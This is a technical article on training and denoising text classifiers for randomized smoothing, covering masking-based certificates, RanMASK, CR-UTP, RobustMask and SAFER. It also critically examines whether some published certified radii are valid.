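# Training and denoising text classifiers for randomized smoothing with masked or perturbed words

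## How accuracy on masked text sets the certified radius

Randomized smoothing builds a classifier whose answer provably stays the same when someone makes a small edit to its input. It makes many randomly damaged copies of a text, labels each copy, and returns the most common label. For text, the usual damage is masking, which replaces a fixed share of the words in each copy, picked at random, with the placeholder token [MASK]. The model that labels the copies is the *base classifier*, and the classifier that returns the most common label is the *smoothed classifier*. Much of the method's appeal is that the base classifier can be any model, of any size or architecture. But how large an edit the guarantee covers depends on how often the base classifier still predicts the right label when most of the words are masked, and ordinary text classifiers do this poorly. Researchers have therefore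 tried fine-tuning base classifiers on damaged text, pretraining them on masked text, and repairing the copies with a language model before classification.

A tiny edit can change a classifier's prediction. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model pretrained to fill in masked words. The classifier labels "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" as positive. Either changing "spend" to "expend" or writing "w0rthwhile" with a zero flips the label to negative. In this setting, the attacker may replace up to d words with anything (a synonym, a typo, an unrelated word) but may not insert or delete words, so the number of words stays the same.

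### Counting the copies that an edit can reach

If smoothing leaves two of the sentence's seven words visible in each copy, there are 21 possible copies, one for each pair of words. The word "spend" is visible in six of them. In the other fifteen it is masked, so replacing it with "expend" leaves the copy unchanged, and the base classifier returns the same label. If the base classifier labels 17 of the 21 original copies positive, an attacker who changes this one word can flip at most six of those labels, which leaves 11 positive votes, still a majority. With 16 positive copies, the worst case leaves ten, too few to guarantee the prediction. The count is the same for any word the attacker picks and any replacement.

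Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved the general version for images, where the attacker changes pixels and the defender blanks most of them out. Zeng and colleagues carried it over to text. Write h for the number of words in the text, k for the number left visible, and d for the number changed. The *vote share* p is the probability that the base classifier returns a given label on a random copy. The *overlap probability* is the chance that at least one of the d changed words stays visible:

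Δ = 1 − C(h−d, k) / C(h, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, so the fraction is the share of copies in which the masks cover every changed word. The smoothed label provably survives any d changes if

p − Δ > 0.5

where a lower bound, estimated from a sample of copies, stands in for the exact p. The largest d that passes this test is the *certified radius*. (Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by an estimated factor β below 1, which makes the test easier to pass.)

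The test is deliberately conservative and counts a copy as lost if even one changed word survives in it. Zeng and colleagues motivate masking by arguing that a few surviving altered words are usually not enough to fool a classifier, and *RobustMask* (2025), which applies random masking to text ranking models, repeats this argument. That may well hold for real attacks, but a base classifier could fail on exactly the copies that contain a changed word, so p alone doesn't justify a stronger guarantee.

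Knowing the vote shares of the other labels helps a little. Levine and Feizi give a second test, in which the top label's share minus Δ must exceed the runner-up's share plus Δ. They also warn that bounding all the shares at once makes the bounds less precise when there are many labels. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a nearly optimal guarantee that a label stays among the top few. No refinement of this kind can certify a prediction when Δ exceeds 0.5, because more than half of the copies then contain a changed word, and even a base classifier that is right on every copy of the original could lose the vote.

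Each masking rate therefore has a *radius limit*, the largest radius that a perfect base classifier could obtain. For the seven-word sentence with two visible words, the limit is 1, because if two words are changed, at least one of them is visible in 11 of the 21 copies, a majority. Perfect accuracy is hard to achieve here because "worthwhile" is visible in only six copies. In the other fifteen, the base classifier must predict "positive" from fragments like "way" and "two".

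### What the vote share buys on a 40-word text

Masking 90% of a 40-word text leaves four words visible. A single changed word is visible in a tenth of the masked copies, so p must exceed 0.600. The table gives this threshold for larger edits and other masking rates, calculated with the formula above.

| Masking rate | Visible words | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | d = 6 | Radius limit |
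|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 0.550 | 0.599 | 0.646 | 0.692 | 0.737 | 0.781 | 11 |
| 90% | 4 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.777 | 0.855 | 0.927 | 0.993 | 6 |
| 80% | 8 | 0.700 | 0.864 | 0.998 | – | – | – | 3 |
| 70% | 12 | 0.800 | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| 50% | 20 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

At 90% masking, raising the vote share from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the certified radius from 3 words to 5. No base classifier can certify seven words, since at least one of the seven is visible in 55% of the copies. The same improvement in vote share adds less under lighter masking. It raises the radius from 1 word to 2 at 80% masking, and from 0 to 1 at 70%, where even a perfect base classifier could certify only 1. At 50% masking, no vote share can certify even one changed word, because that word is visible in exactly half of the copies.

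A vote share of 0.95 at 80% masking certifies two words. If 90% of the same text is masked instead, the vote share can fall to 0.70 before the radius drops below two, and the radius grows if the vote share stays above 0.777. A few extra points of accuracy on lightly masked text therefore do very little to increase the radius. It matters more that the base classifier stays accurate at the masking rates where larger radii are possible.

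At a given masking rate, the limit in words hardly depends on the length of the text. In a long text the masks fall on different words almost independently, so the chance that they cover all d changed words is close to the masking rate raised to the power d. Since 0.9 to the sixth is 0.53 and 0.9 to the seventh is 0.48, the limit for a 400-word review under 90% masking is also six words. That is 15% of the short text but only 1.5% of the review. A long text can be masked more heavily, however. With four visible words out of 400, the limit rises to 63 words, although a model may not be able to label a review from so few words.

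Levine and Feizi tested smoothing with different numbers of visible pixels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. They report the *median certified robustness*, the largest number of changed pixels that smoothing certifies for at least half of the test inputs, with misclassified inputs counted as failures. With 20 visible pixels, the smoothed classifier labelled 90.3% of the digits correctly and the median was 3 pixels. With 45 visible pixels, accuracy was 96.7% and the median was 8 pixels, and with 100, accuracy was 98.8% and the median was 4 pixels. Accuracy kept rising as more pixels became visible, but the median certified robustness peaked at 40 to 45 visible pixels and then fell.

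The formula explains the peak in the median certified radius. The radius limits for 20, 45 and 100 visible pixels are 26, 11 and 5. At 100 pixels the median is 4, so a better base classifier could raise it by at most 1. At 20 pixels the median is 3, and the whole gap of 23 is due to the weakness of the base classifier. A better base classifier should therefore increase the radius both by raising p at the current masking rate and by making a heavier masking rate worth using.

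Average accuracy on masked copies is an imperfect guide to the certified radius, because the radius depends on p, the vote share for a single text. For example, two base classifiers might both be right on 80% of masked copies of 40-word texts, at 90% masking. If the first has a vote share of 0.80 on every text, smoothing certifies all the texts for three changed words and none for four. If the second is right on every copy of 80% of the texts and wrong on every copy of the rest, smoothing certifies 80% of the texts for six changed words. *Certified accuracy* at d is the share of test texts with a correct label and a radius of at least d. The first classifier has higher certified accuracy up to d = 3, and the second has higher certified accuracy from d = 4 to d = 6.

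Real base classifiers seem uneven in this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Levine and Feizi's base classifier was right on 74% of test copies with 75 of 1,024 pixels visible, yet the median certified robustness was 7 pixels. Under the formula, a median of 7 requires a vote share above 0.91 on at least half of the images, so the other half must have averaged below 0.57. The same network was right on 99% of copies of its training images. It had memorised them even though training almost never repeats the same fragment. This surprised Levine and Feizi, and it means that random masking during training does not prevent overfitting.

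The type of corruption also affects the certified radius by changing the base classifier's accuracy. A competing scheme by Lee and colleagues replaced pixels with random values instead of blanks, so the base classifier could not tell the surviving pixels from the noise. Levine and Feizi compared the two schemes at a setting where both need a vote share of 0.596 to certify a radius of one pixel on an ImageNet-sized photograph. Under the simplifying assumption that images are uniformly distributed, a blanked copy carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original and a noised copy about 51,000, even though slightly fewer original pixels survive the blanking. On MNIST, the median certified radius was 8 pixels with blanks and 4 with noise. An explicit [MASK] token gives a text classifier the same advantage by marking which words are missing.

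### Estimating the vote share from a sample of copies

Exact vote shares are rarely available because there are usually too many possible copies to classify. A 40-word text has 91,390 possible copies with four visible words and about 77 million with eight. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the sampling procedure that later work on text adopted. A small batch of random copies is used only to guess the winning label. A larger, fresh batch is then drawn, and the number of votes for that label gives a lower bound on p that is valid with probability at least 1 − α. The certificate uses this bound in place of p.

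The standard lower bound on p is the Clopper-Pearson bound. If p were below it, a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of at most α. Suppose the base classifier labels 80% of the sampled copies correctly and α is 0.05. With 100 copies, the bound is about 0.72, which certifies two changed words in the 40-word example at 90% masking. With 5,000 copies, the bound rises to about 0.79, which certifies three, even though the classifier is no more accurate.

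Sampling also limits the radius. If all n copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n), which is below 1. With α = 0.05, 100 unanimous copies give a bound of 0.970, enough to certify five changed words. Certifying six requires 0.993, which takes 401 unanimous copies. A small sample can therefore make measured gains from a better base classifier disappear near the radius limit. Published radii were also computed with different settings. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies for the bound and Zeng and colleagues 5,000, both with α = 0.05, while Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies with α = 0.001.

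A setting of α = 0.05 means that, over repeated sampling, the bound may be too high for up to one text in twenty. Usually it is too low. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) points out that the Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative, most visibly when p is close to 1. When p is above α^(1/n), the bound can never be too high, so the allowance for error goes unused for the values of p that give the largest radii. The paper gives a randomized version of the bound that uses the full allowance and is never looser, along with a method that stops drawing copies once the answer is clear.

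The certificate covers the majority vote over all possible copies, but a deployed system votes over only a sample of them. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the system abstain when the sampled vote is too close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may still be able to push the vote towards a tie and force many abstentions, even though the majority label over all copies does not change.

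### What a denoiser may receive as input

The proof places no condition on how the base classifier arrives at its labels, so researchers can put a denoiser in front of an existing model. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) did this for images in *Denoised Smoothing*, placing a trained denoiser before a fixed classifier and treating the pair as the new base classifier. Every noisy copy passes through both, so the vote share p and the certificate apply to the pair, not to the original model. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise notes that certification remains valid with a denoiser in place. The denoiser only has to cope with the random noise that the defender added, not find or undo the attacker's change, which would be much harder.

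The same counting argument applies when a language model fills in the masked words before classification. In a copy of the seven-word sentence where only "worthwhile" and "two" are visible, the masked string is the same whether or not the attacker changed "spend" to "expend". A language model that fills in the blanks from this string alone therefore produces the same completed sentence, and the classifier returns the same label. So changing "spend" can still affect only the six copies in which that word is visible. Gietz and Kalita (2024) give this proof for *MaskPure*, a system that masks words, refills them with a BERT model and takes a vote.

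Their proof assumes that the filler is deterministic, but the result also holds for a random filler. A random filler may turn the same masked string into different sentences, but the probability of each sentence is the same whether the string came from the original or the altered text. The votes from copies in which every changed word is masked therefore agree in expectation, which is enough for the inequality to hold. Cohen and colleagues state their theorem, for Gaussian noise on images, for any "deterministic or random function". Estimating p does require either independent draws across the sampled copies or one random seed that the defender fixes in advance and keeps.

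The denoiser may use only the masked copy and randomness independent of the input. This condition is easy to break by accident, for example by looking up synonyms of the word under each mask or by including the full text in a prompt "for context". The altered word can then influence copies in which it is supposed to be hidden, and Δ no longer bounds the effect of the change. A random seed computed from the full text also breaks the condition, as does a prompt that gives a language model several masked copies of one text together, because words hidden in one copy may be visible in another. In all of these cases the system can still report a vote share and a radius, but the radius is not a valid certificate.

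*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses one language model both to fill in the masks and to classify the result. As defined in the paper, the smoothed classifier applies the denoiser only to the masked copy, so it meets the condition.

The condition also limits how much a denoiser can help. A denoiser can use general knowledge of language to fill in the masked words, but the completed sentence contains no more information about the original text than the visible words do. A classifier that already made the best possible use of masked text would therefore gain nothing from a denoiser. An off-the-shelf classifier can still gain a lot, because it was not trained on masked text and a completed sentence looks more like its training data. Salman and colleagues treat classifiers trained directly on noisy images as the upper limit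 for their own denoising method.

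## RanMASK: fine-tuning an encoder on masked text

The most direct way to raise the vote share is to train the base classifier on the kind of damaged text it will later label. Zeng and colleagues did this in RanMASK, their masking-based system for text. This is *noise-augmented fine-tuning*, in which the training texts get the same noise that smoothing applies at test time. They started mainly from RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT. Both models are encoders, which read a whole text at once and turn it into a list of numbers, from which a small added layer predicts the label. The pretraining text for both also contained [MASK] tokens, so masked text is not an entirely new kind of input for either model.

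### The training loop

RanMASK differs from ordinary fine-tuning only in that it masks words in the training texts. At each step, the training program draws 32 labelled texts, masks the chosen share of the words in each at random, and adjusts the model's weights to make the correct labels more probable for the masked versions. Each text keeps its label however many words are masked. A news item is still labelled "sports" even if the masks cover every word about sport, so the model also learns what to guess when the remaining words don't indicate the label.

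Each pass over the training data masks different words in a text. Training lasts at most 20 passes, so the model sees at most 20 of the many possible masked versions of any text. It therefore has to learn which kinds of fragment go with a label. The training objective rewards correct predictions on masked texts in general, with no extra reward for raising a particular text's vote share above the threshold for a larger certified radius.

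Zeng and colleagues trained a separate model for each masking rate. Every new rate requires a full training run, and a defender has to choose a rate before deployment.

### Topic survives heavy masking better than sentiment

The main tests used two datasets. AG News contains news items averaging 43 words, labelled by topic (world, sports, business or science). SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, typically about 19 words long, labelled positive or negative. The table gives the accuracy and median certified robustness (in words) that Zeng and colleagues reported for the smoothed classifier. For comparison, it also gives the radius limit for texts of typical length, calculated from the overlap probability.

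| Masking rate | AG News accuracy | AG News reported median | Radius limit, 40 words | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 reported median | Radius limit, 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | – | – | 92.4% | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | – | – | – | 92.4% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 | 91.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 0 | 89.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 | 84.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 65% | 95.0% | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
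| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 | 83.3% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% | 93.9% | 3 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 3 | 81.4% | 2 | 2 |
| 85% | 92.2% | 4 | 4 | – | – | – |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 | 49.6% | none | 5 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 11 | – | – | – |

Several of the reported medians exceed the radius limit, which should be impossible. The accuracies don't have this problem, but they come from 1,000 test texts per dataset, so a difference of about a point may be chance. On AG News, accuracy falls by only five points between 40% and 90% masking. On SST-2, it falls by eleven points between 20% and 80% masking, and at 90% the classifier does no better than guessing.

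Length explains part of the difference, since 90% masking leaves about four visible words in a news item and two in a film review. But at 95% masking, a 43-word news item also has only two visible words, and the smoothed classifier still picks the right one of four topics 85.8% of the time. Two words are evidently a better guide to a news item's topic than to a review's sentiment.

Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the number of words that indicate the label. One of their example texts is "Season grades for every college football team this fall". Leaving two of its nine words visible gives 36 possible masked copies, 26 of which show at least one of "season", "college", "football" and "team". A single sentiment word in a nine-word sentence would be visible in eight of the 36. They illustrate the sentiment case with a text that has one positive word, "love", among neutral ones. Below 50%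 masking, "love" is visible in most copies, and those copies alone can decide the vote. Above 50%, the outcome depends on copies in which "love" is masked.

This can't fully explain the SST-2 results, because accuracy is still 81.4% at 80% masking, where any given word is visible in only a fifth of the copies. Either many reviews contain several sentiment words or the neutral words also help predict the label. Zeng and colleagues concluded from the collapse at 90% masking that training a model at this rate is impossible, but a base classifier that recognises every visible sentiment word could produce much the same result. Suppose it answers "positive" whenever it sees no sentiment word, and each text contains just one. Every negative text then receives 90% positive votes and is misclassified. If half of the texts are negative, the base classifier is right on 55% of the copies, but majority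 voting amplifies its default answer and is right on only 50% of the texts.

Tests with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms until the predicted label changes, fit the explanation about label-carrying words. On AG News at 90% masking, RanMASK's accuracy rises from 30.4% for texts of 11 to 20 words to 66.3% for texts of more than 50. On SST-2, with a model for 30% masking, it stays between 12% and 16% at all lengths. Longer news items contain more topic words, but longer reviews don't contain many more sentiment words.

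### What the masked training contributes

None of these results isolates the effect of fine-tuning on masked text, because Zeng and colleagues do not report how RoBERTa performs on masked copies after fine-tuning on intact texts.

*CR-UTP* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) offers the nearest available comparison. It classified SST-2 sentences by prompting RoBERTa-large without changing the model's weights, using 16 labelled examples per class. With an ordinary prompt, accuracy fell from 91.3% at 10% masking to 51.8% at 90%. At 70% masking it was 70.5%, compared with 83.3% for RanMASK, which suggests that fine-tuning on masked text adds about 13 percentage points.

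That estimate is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives about 81% for what appears to be the same baseline, dataset and masking rate, which would shrink the benefit to about two points. The lower figure, 70.5%, is consistent with the paper's discussion, which reports a drop of over 22 points from the unmasked accuracy of 92.7%. Even if 70.5% is right, fine-tuning on a full set of intact reviews might have closed some of the gap without any masks.

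A cleaner comparison exists for ranking, although with a different kind of noise. *RobustMask* includes results for CertDR, an earlier smoothing method for search engines that replaces words with random synonyms instead of masking them. The measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the first correct search result and counts results below tenth place as zero. Without smoothing, the ranking model scored 34.3 on a scale of 100. Smoothing reduced this to 19.5, and CertDR's data augmentation, which trains the model on randomly substituted text, raised it to 31.9, recovering more than four-fifths of the loss. Masked training plausibly does the same for a masked classifier, but this is an inference. Zhang and colleagues later used RanMASK without fine-tuning as a baseline for a much larger language model.

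### The factor β

The ordinary certificate overstates what an attacker can do, because it also counts as lost the copies that the base classifier already mislabels. The factor β by which Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ corrects for this. It is the share of correct labels among the copies in which at least one changed word is visible. An attack can lower the vote share by at most βΔ, so the test becomes

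p − βΔ > 0.5

The theorem is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker changes, and the defender doesn't know these in advance. A valid certificate therefore needs the largest β over all possible choices of words. In a 40-word text, there are 40 choices if the attacker changes one word and 658,008 if the attacker changes five.

Zeng and colleagues instead estimated β by choosing the changed positions at random and averaging the results. On both datasets, the average was almost identical to p at every masking rate they tried, so they set β equal to p in all their experiments.

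The agreement follows from arithmetic and holds for any classifier. All copies of a text have the same number of visible words, so each copy overlaps with the same number of possible choices of changed words. Averaging over all the choices therefore counts every copy equally often and gives exactly p. The small differences that Zeng and colleagues measured can only be sampling noise. *RobustMask* repeats the experiment for ranking models and, as expected, finds nearly the same agreement in a model without masked fine-tuning.

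An attacker chooses the most damaging word, not an average one. Take a 40-word review with two possible labels, at 90% masking. Suppose the base classifier is right whenever "love" is visible and right on 51% of the other copies. The vote share is then

p = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.51 = 0.559

With β = p, the left side of the test is 0.559 − 0.559 × 0.1 = 0.503. This exceeds 0.5, so the test certifies the review for one changed word. But an attacker can replace "love" with a word that makes the classifier vote wrongly on every copy that shows it. The vote share then drops to 0.459, and the label flips. The true β is 1 for "love" and about 0.548 for each of the other 39 words, and the average over all 40 is 0.559, exactly p. The ordinary test, with β = 1, gives 0.459 and correctly does not certify the review.

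Setting β to p lowers the vote share that each radius requires. At 90% masking of a 40-word text, four changed words need a vote share of 0.776 instead of 0.855, so a base classifier with a vote share of 0.80 seems to certify four words when the valid radius is three. The shortcut matters less as p approaches 1, because β then approaches 1 too. It therefore leaves the radius limit unchanged and inflates the results of mediocre base classifiers most. It is riskiest for sentiment, where one word can determine the label. In a news item, the correct votes depend on many words, and β for the worst choice of changed words may be only a little above p.

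### The reported radii are probably one word too high

Even with β = p, some of the reported medians can't be right. At 20% masking, any single word is visible in 80% of the copies. The left side of the test is then p − 0.8p = 0.2p, which is at most 0.2, so no text can pass for even one changed word. Yet the reported median on SST-2 is 1. The medians at 30% and 40% masking are impossible for the same reason. On AG News, the reported median is one above the limit for a 40-word text at every masking rate from 40% to 75%.

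The printed certification procedure may explain this. It starts at d = 0, raises d until the test fails, and returns the value at which it failed, which is one higher than the last value that passed. At 20% masking, every correctly labelled text with a clear enough majority passes at d = 0 and fails at d = 1, so the procedure returns 1 for all of them.

The other statistic in the tables, the *median certified rate*, supports the same conclusion. It is the median of each text's radius divided by its length. On SST-2 at 20% masking it is 5.26%, or 1/19, and the median SST-2 sentence is about 19 words long. On AG News at 40% masking it is 2.6%, or about 1/38, and the median text is about 38 words long. We would expect these values if nearly every text received a radius of one word, whatever its vote share.

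Zeng and colleagues note that a two-word text with one word masked can never meet the condition, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The same reasoning applies to any text with half of its words masked, yet they report a median of 1 on both datasets for 50% masking.

The 2021 preprint by Zeng and colleagues and the 2023 journal version contain the same tables and procedure. Based on these, RanMASK's best results are most likely four words on AG News and one on SST-2, not five and two. The released code might differ from the published procedure, so only a rerun would settle which figures are right.

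Those corrected figures still rely on β = p, but we can use them to estimate the vote share and then compute an ordinary certificate. For a 43-word news item at 90% masking, a radius of four under the β = p test implies a vote share between about 0.75 and 0.84. Nearly all of that range certifies three words under the ordinary test. For a 19-word review at 80% masking, a radius of one implies a vote share between 0.63 and 0.81, and the ordinary test certifies one word only if the share is above 0.71. A valid median would therefore be about three words on AG News and one or none on SST-2. These are estimates for texts of typical length, since the paper doesn't list the individual vote shares.

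At 90% masking, RanMASK's smoothed classifier labels 91.1% of the news items correctly, but on the typical item its base classifier is right on only 75% to 84% of the masked copies. A perfect base classifier would certify six words at the same masking rate, and fine-tuning on masked text gets about halfway to that.

The apparent error also affected the masking rates Zeng and colleagues chose for two other datasets: IMDB, which contains film reviews averaging 255 words, and SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset they chose the rate with the highest median certified robustness on held-out data, which was 30% for IMDB and 15% for SNLI. Neither rate is high enough to certify a prediction against even one changed word, although IMDB reviews are long enough to allow much heavier masking. The light masking did raise accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews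 from 91.5% to about 93%. They suspect that it stopped the model from relying on irrelevant words.

### Resistance to actual attacks

The errors in the radii don't affect tests with attack programs, because those tests don't depend on the certificate. On AG News, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier to 15.8%. With RanMASK at 90% masking, accuracy under the same attack was 55.1%.

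Some of that improvement comes from the voting rather than the model. TextFooler uses small changes in the classifier's output to find which words matter, and a vote count often doesn't change when a single word does. Zeng and colleagues also tested a version that averages the base classifier's raw scores over the copies, which gives the attacker a finer signal, and accuracy under attack fell to 42.7%. The effect is far larger at 5% masking, where a BERT-based version kept 68.6% accuracy with votes and 13.2% with averaged scores. Counting votes thus made this model, which has no certified robustness, look stronger than the one for 90% masking. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaged scores for measuring how well a defence works.

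For SST-2, they also used a language model to estimate how probable each word is in its context, and masked improbable words more often because an attacker is more likely to have put them there. This raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 12.9% to 23.4%. The certificate doesn't cover this variant, because the mask positions now depend on the text. Changing one word can affect which other words are masked, so copies in which the changed word is masked no longer have the same probability before and after the attack.

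### Masked fine-tuning for search rankings

*RobustMask* (December 2025) applies the RanMASK method to models that rank search results. The attacker edits a low-ranked document to raise its rank. The base model is a BERT network that reads a query with two passages and predicts which passage is more relevant. As in RanMASK, fine-tuning masks each mini-batch at a fixed rate before the gradient step. The training data include every pair of passages in both orders to keep the labels balanced.

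Masking lowers this model's ranking quality very little. On MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries with passages of 58 words on average, the mean reciprocal rank was 34.3 without masking, 34.0 at 30% masking and 34.1 at 60%. On TREC DL 2019, a smaller test set with more detailed relevance ratings, it fell from 85.7 without masking to 84.5 at 30% and 83.6 at 60%. A second measure, which takes the order of all top ten results into account, rose slightly on the same set. Relevance to a query, like topic, seems easier to recognize from masked text than sentiment is, and at 60% masking a typical passage still has 23 visible words.

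Attacks became less effective as masking increased. Keyword stuffing, which inserts the query into the document, got documents into the top ten in 92.9% of attempts against an undefended BERT model. The rate fell to 64.3% at 30% masking, 33.3% at 60% and 11.9% at 90%.

The certified results are much weaker evidence. *RobustMask* claims to certify more than 20% of the top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of their content. Its proof bounds how far an edit can raise a document's average score over masked copies. The bound contains a factor β, which here is the average score of the edited document. The defender can't measure that before the attack, so the procedure estimates it from the current document. This effectively assumes that the edit won't raise the score, which is what the certificate is supposed to prove.

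The printed theorem also divides the bound by the number of possible masked copies, which is about 40 million for a 58-word passage with six visible words. With this divisor, the test would pass for almost any difference in score between two documents, no matter how many words the attacker changed. The certification loop also returns the first radius that fails, as RanMASK's does. The published percentages may come from a program that differs from the printed formulas, but as documented they don't establish a guarantee.

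### Searching for a prompt that tolerates masks

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights and enough labelled data. A defender may have neither when using a large language model that classifies through a prompt. Lou and colleagues designed CR-UTP for this case. It searches for extra prompt words that make the model more accurate on masked text, without changing the weights.

CR-UTP uses a small language model, distilGPT-2, to propose up to five tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to the ordinary prompt. The classifier then uses the extended prompt to label masked training sentences, and the proposal receives two scores. The first measures how far the correct label scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. The second is higher when the predictions on masked sentences are closer to those the ordinary prompt gives on the same sentences unmasked. This second score helps because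 there are only 16 examples per class, and masking 70% of their words leaves little to learn from. The search uses reinforcement learning to train a small layer added to distilGPT-2 and takes about 3.8 hours on one consumer graphics card. The trained model can then produce further prompts in seconds.

CR-UTP then keeps the five best prompts. Each prompt labels every masked copy, a majority vote among the five sets that copy's label, and the usual vote over copies follows. The ordinary certificate still applies because the five prompts together form one base classifier, which is fixed in advance and takes only the masked copy as input.

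At 70% masking, the scores and the extra prompts raised accuracy as follows:

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 70.5% | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Search with the first score only | 81.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| Search with both scores | 84.9% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Five prompts | 85.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% |

Most of the gain on SST-2 and Yelp, a set of customer reviews, comes from rewarding accuracy on masked sentences. On AG News, the ordinary prompt already works fairly well on masked text, and each step adds only about a point. This is consistent with the difference between topic and sentiment classification in RanMASK. If the conflicting baseline of 81% is correct, the gain on SST-2 is about five points instead of 15.

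The final SST-2 accuracy is slightly above RanMASK's 83.3% at the same masking rate, with far less training data. The comparison is loose because Zeng and colleagues don't specify the size of their RoBERTa model. At 90% masking, a single prompt found by search reached 57.8% on SST-2, compared with 51.8% for an ordinary prompt and 49.6% for RanMASK. If these differences are real, two visible words carry some usable information about sentiment, and part of RanMASK's collapse at this rate was due to inadequate training.

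Lou and colleagues designed the system to defend against universal triggers, short word sequences that change the label of almost any text an attacker adds them to. They calculate that a defender must mask more than 70.7% of the words to hide both words of a two-word trigger in most copies, which is the same constraint as the radius limit. Their main experiments masked slightly less, 70%. The masking certificate doesn't cover these attacks because they insert words, so the drop in one attack's success rate on SST-2, from 85% to 51%, is an empirical result and not a certified one.

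Labelling each copy with five prompts instead of one takes five times as many model calls, unless the defender draws fewer copies. Lou and colleagues compared one prompt on 5,000 copies with five prompts on 1,000 copies, which take the same number of calls. Certified accuracy was 54.5% with one prompt and 58.1% with five. The smaller sample loosens the lower bound on the vote share, but the more accurate base classifier more than offset this. The paper doesn't state the radius for these percentages. It takes its certificate from RanMASK's theorem, so the validity of the percentages depends on how the program set β.

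## SAFER, Text-CRS, CERT-ED and AdaptDel: training on swapped, noised and deleted words

RanMASK's training loop can use any kind of random damage in place of masks. The choice of damage determines which edits the certificate can cover and how much of the text the base classifier can still use. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) swaps words for random synonyms. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of noise for each type of edit and applies it to the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes words at random, and *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, varies the deletion rate from text to text.

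The table illustrates what each kind of noise might do to "A worthwhile way to spend two hours".

| Noise | A possible training example | Edits that the certificate addresses |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | "A worthy way to devote two hours" | Swaps between listed synonyms, in any number of words |
| Text-CRS, substitution | "A worthy way to spend two hours" | Swaps between listed synonyms, up to a total distance |
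| Text-CRS, reordering | "way A worthwhile two to spend hours" | Moved words, up to a total number of positions |
| Text-CRS, insertion | All seven words in random order, with random numbers added to their vectors | Moved words plus a limited change to the vectors |
| Text-CRS, deletion | "hours (blank) A (blank) spend way (blank)" | Moved words plus a limited number of blanked words |
| CERT-ED and AdaptDel | "worthwhile two" | Replaced, inserted and deleted words, up to a total number |

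### Random synonyms in SAFER

SAFER's attacker may change every word of the text, but only to synonyms from a fixed table. Two words count as synonyms if their GloVe vectors, learned from which words occur together, point in nearly the same direction. For the noise, Ye and colleagues gave each word a longer list of up to K words, where K is normally 100. The list includes the word itself and words connected to it by a chain of synonyms, with the closest chosen first.

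To make a training example, the program replaces every word with one drawn from that word's list, where each entry is equally likely. A word with a full list of 100 stays the same 1% of the time, while a word without synonyms never changes. The program draws new replacements for each mini-batch, and smoothing uses the same lists and probabilities at test time.

The lists have to be long because the certificate depends on how much they overlap. When an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the noise draws from the synonym's list instead. If the two lists share 98 of their 100 words, the swap makes little difference to the random copies. For two labels, the test is again p − Δ > 0.5, where Δ is now the chance that a copy of the original contains a word that could not have come from the altered text. With ten replaceable words and 98% overlap for each, Δ is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 0.18, so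 the vote share must exceed 0.68. With 95% overlap, it must exceed 0.90. If a cluster of connected synonyms has at most K words, all its members have the same list, and swapping one for another does not affect the vote.

Raising K therefore makes certification easier and classification harder. Ye and colleagues measured both effects on IMDB film reviews with a small convolutional network, which classifies text from short runs of neighbouring words:

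| Words per list (K) | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% | 22.9 |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% | 11.2 |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% | 6.9 |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% | 2.4 |

Certified accuracy is almost the same at both ends of the table, but for different reasons. With K = 20, the smoothed classifier gets most reviews right, but the lists overlap too little to certify many of them. With K = 1,000, it can certify nearly everything it gets right, but it gets fewer reviews right because the noise replaces too many words with loosely related ones. A base classifier that coped better with long lists would therefore raise certified accuracy at K = 1,000.

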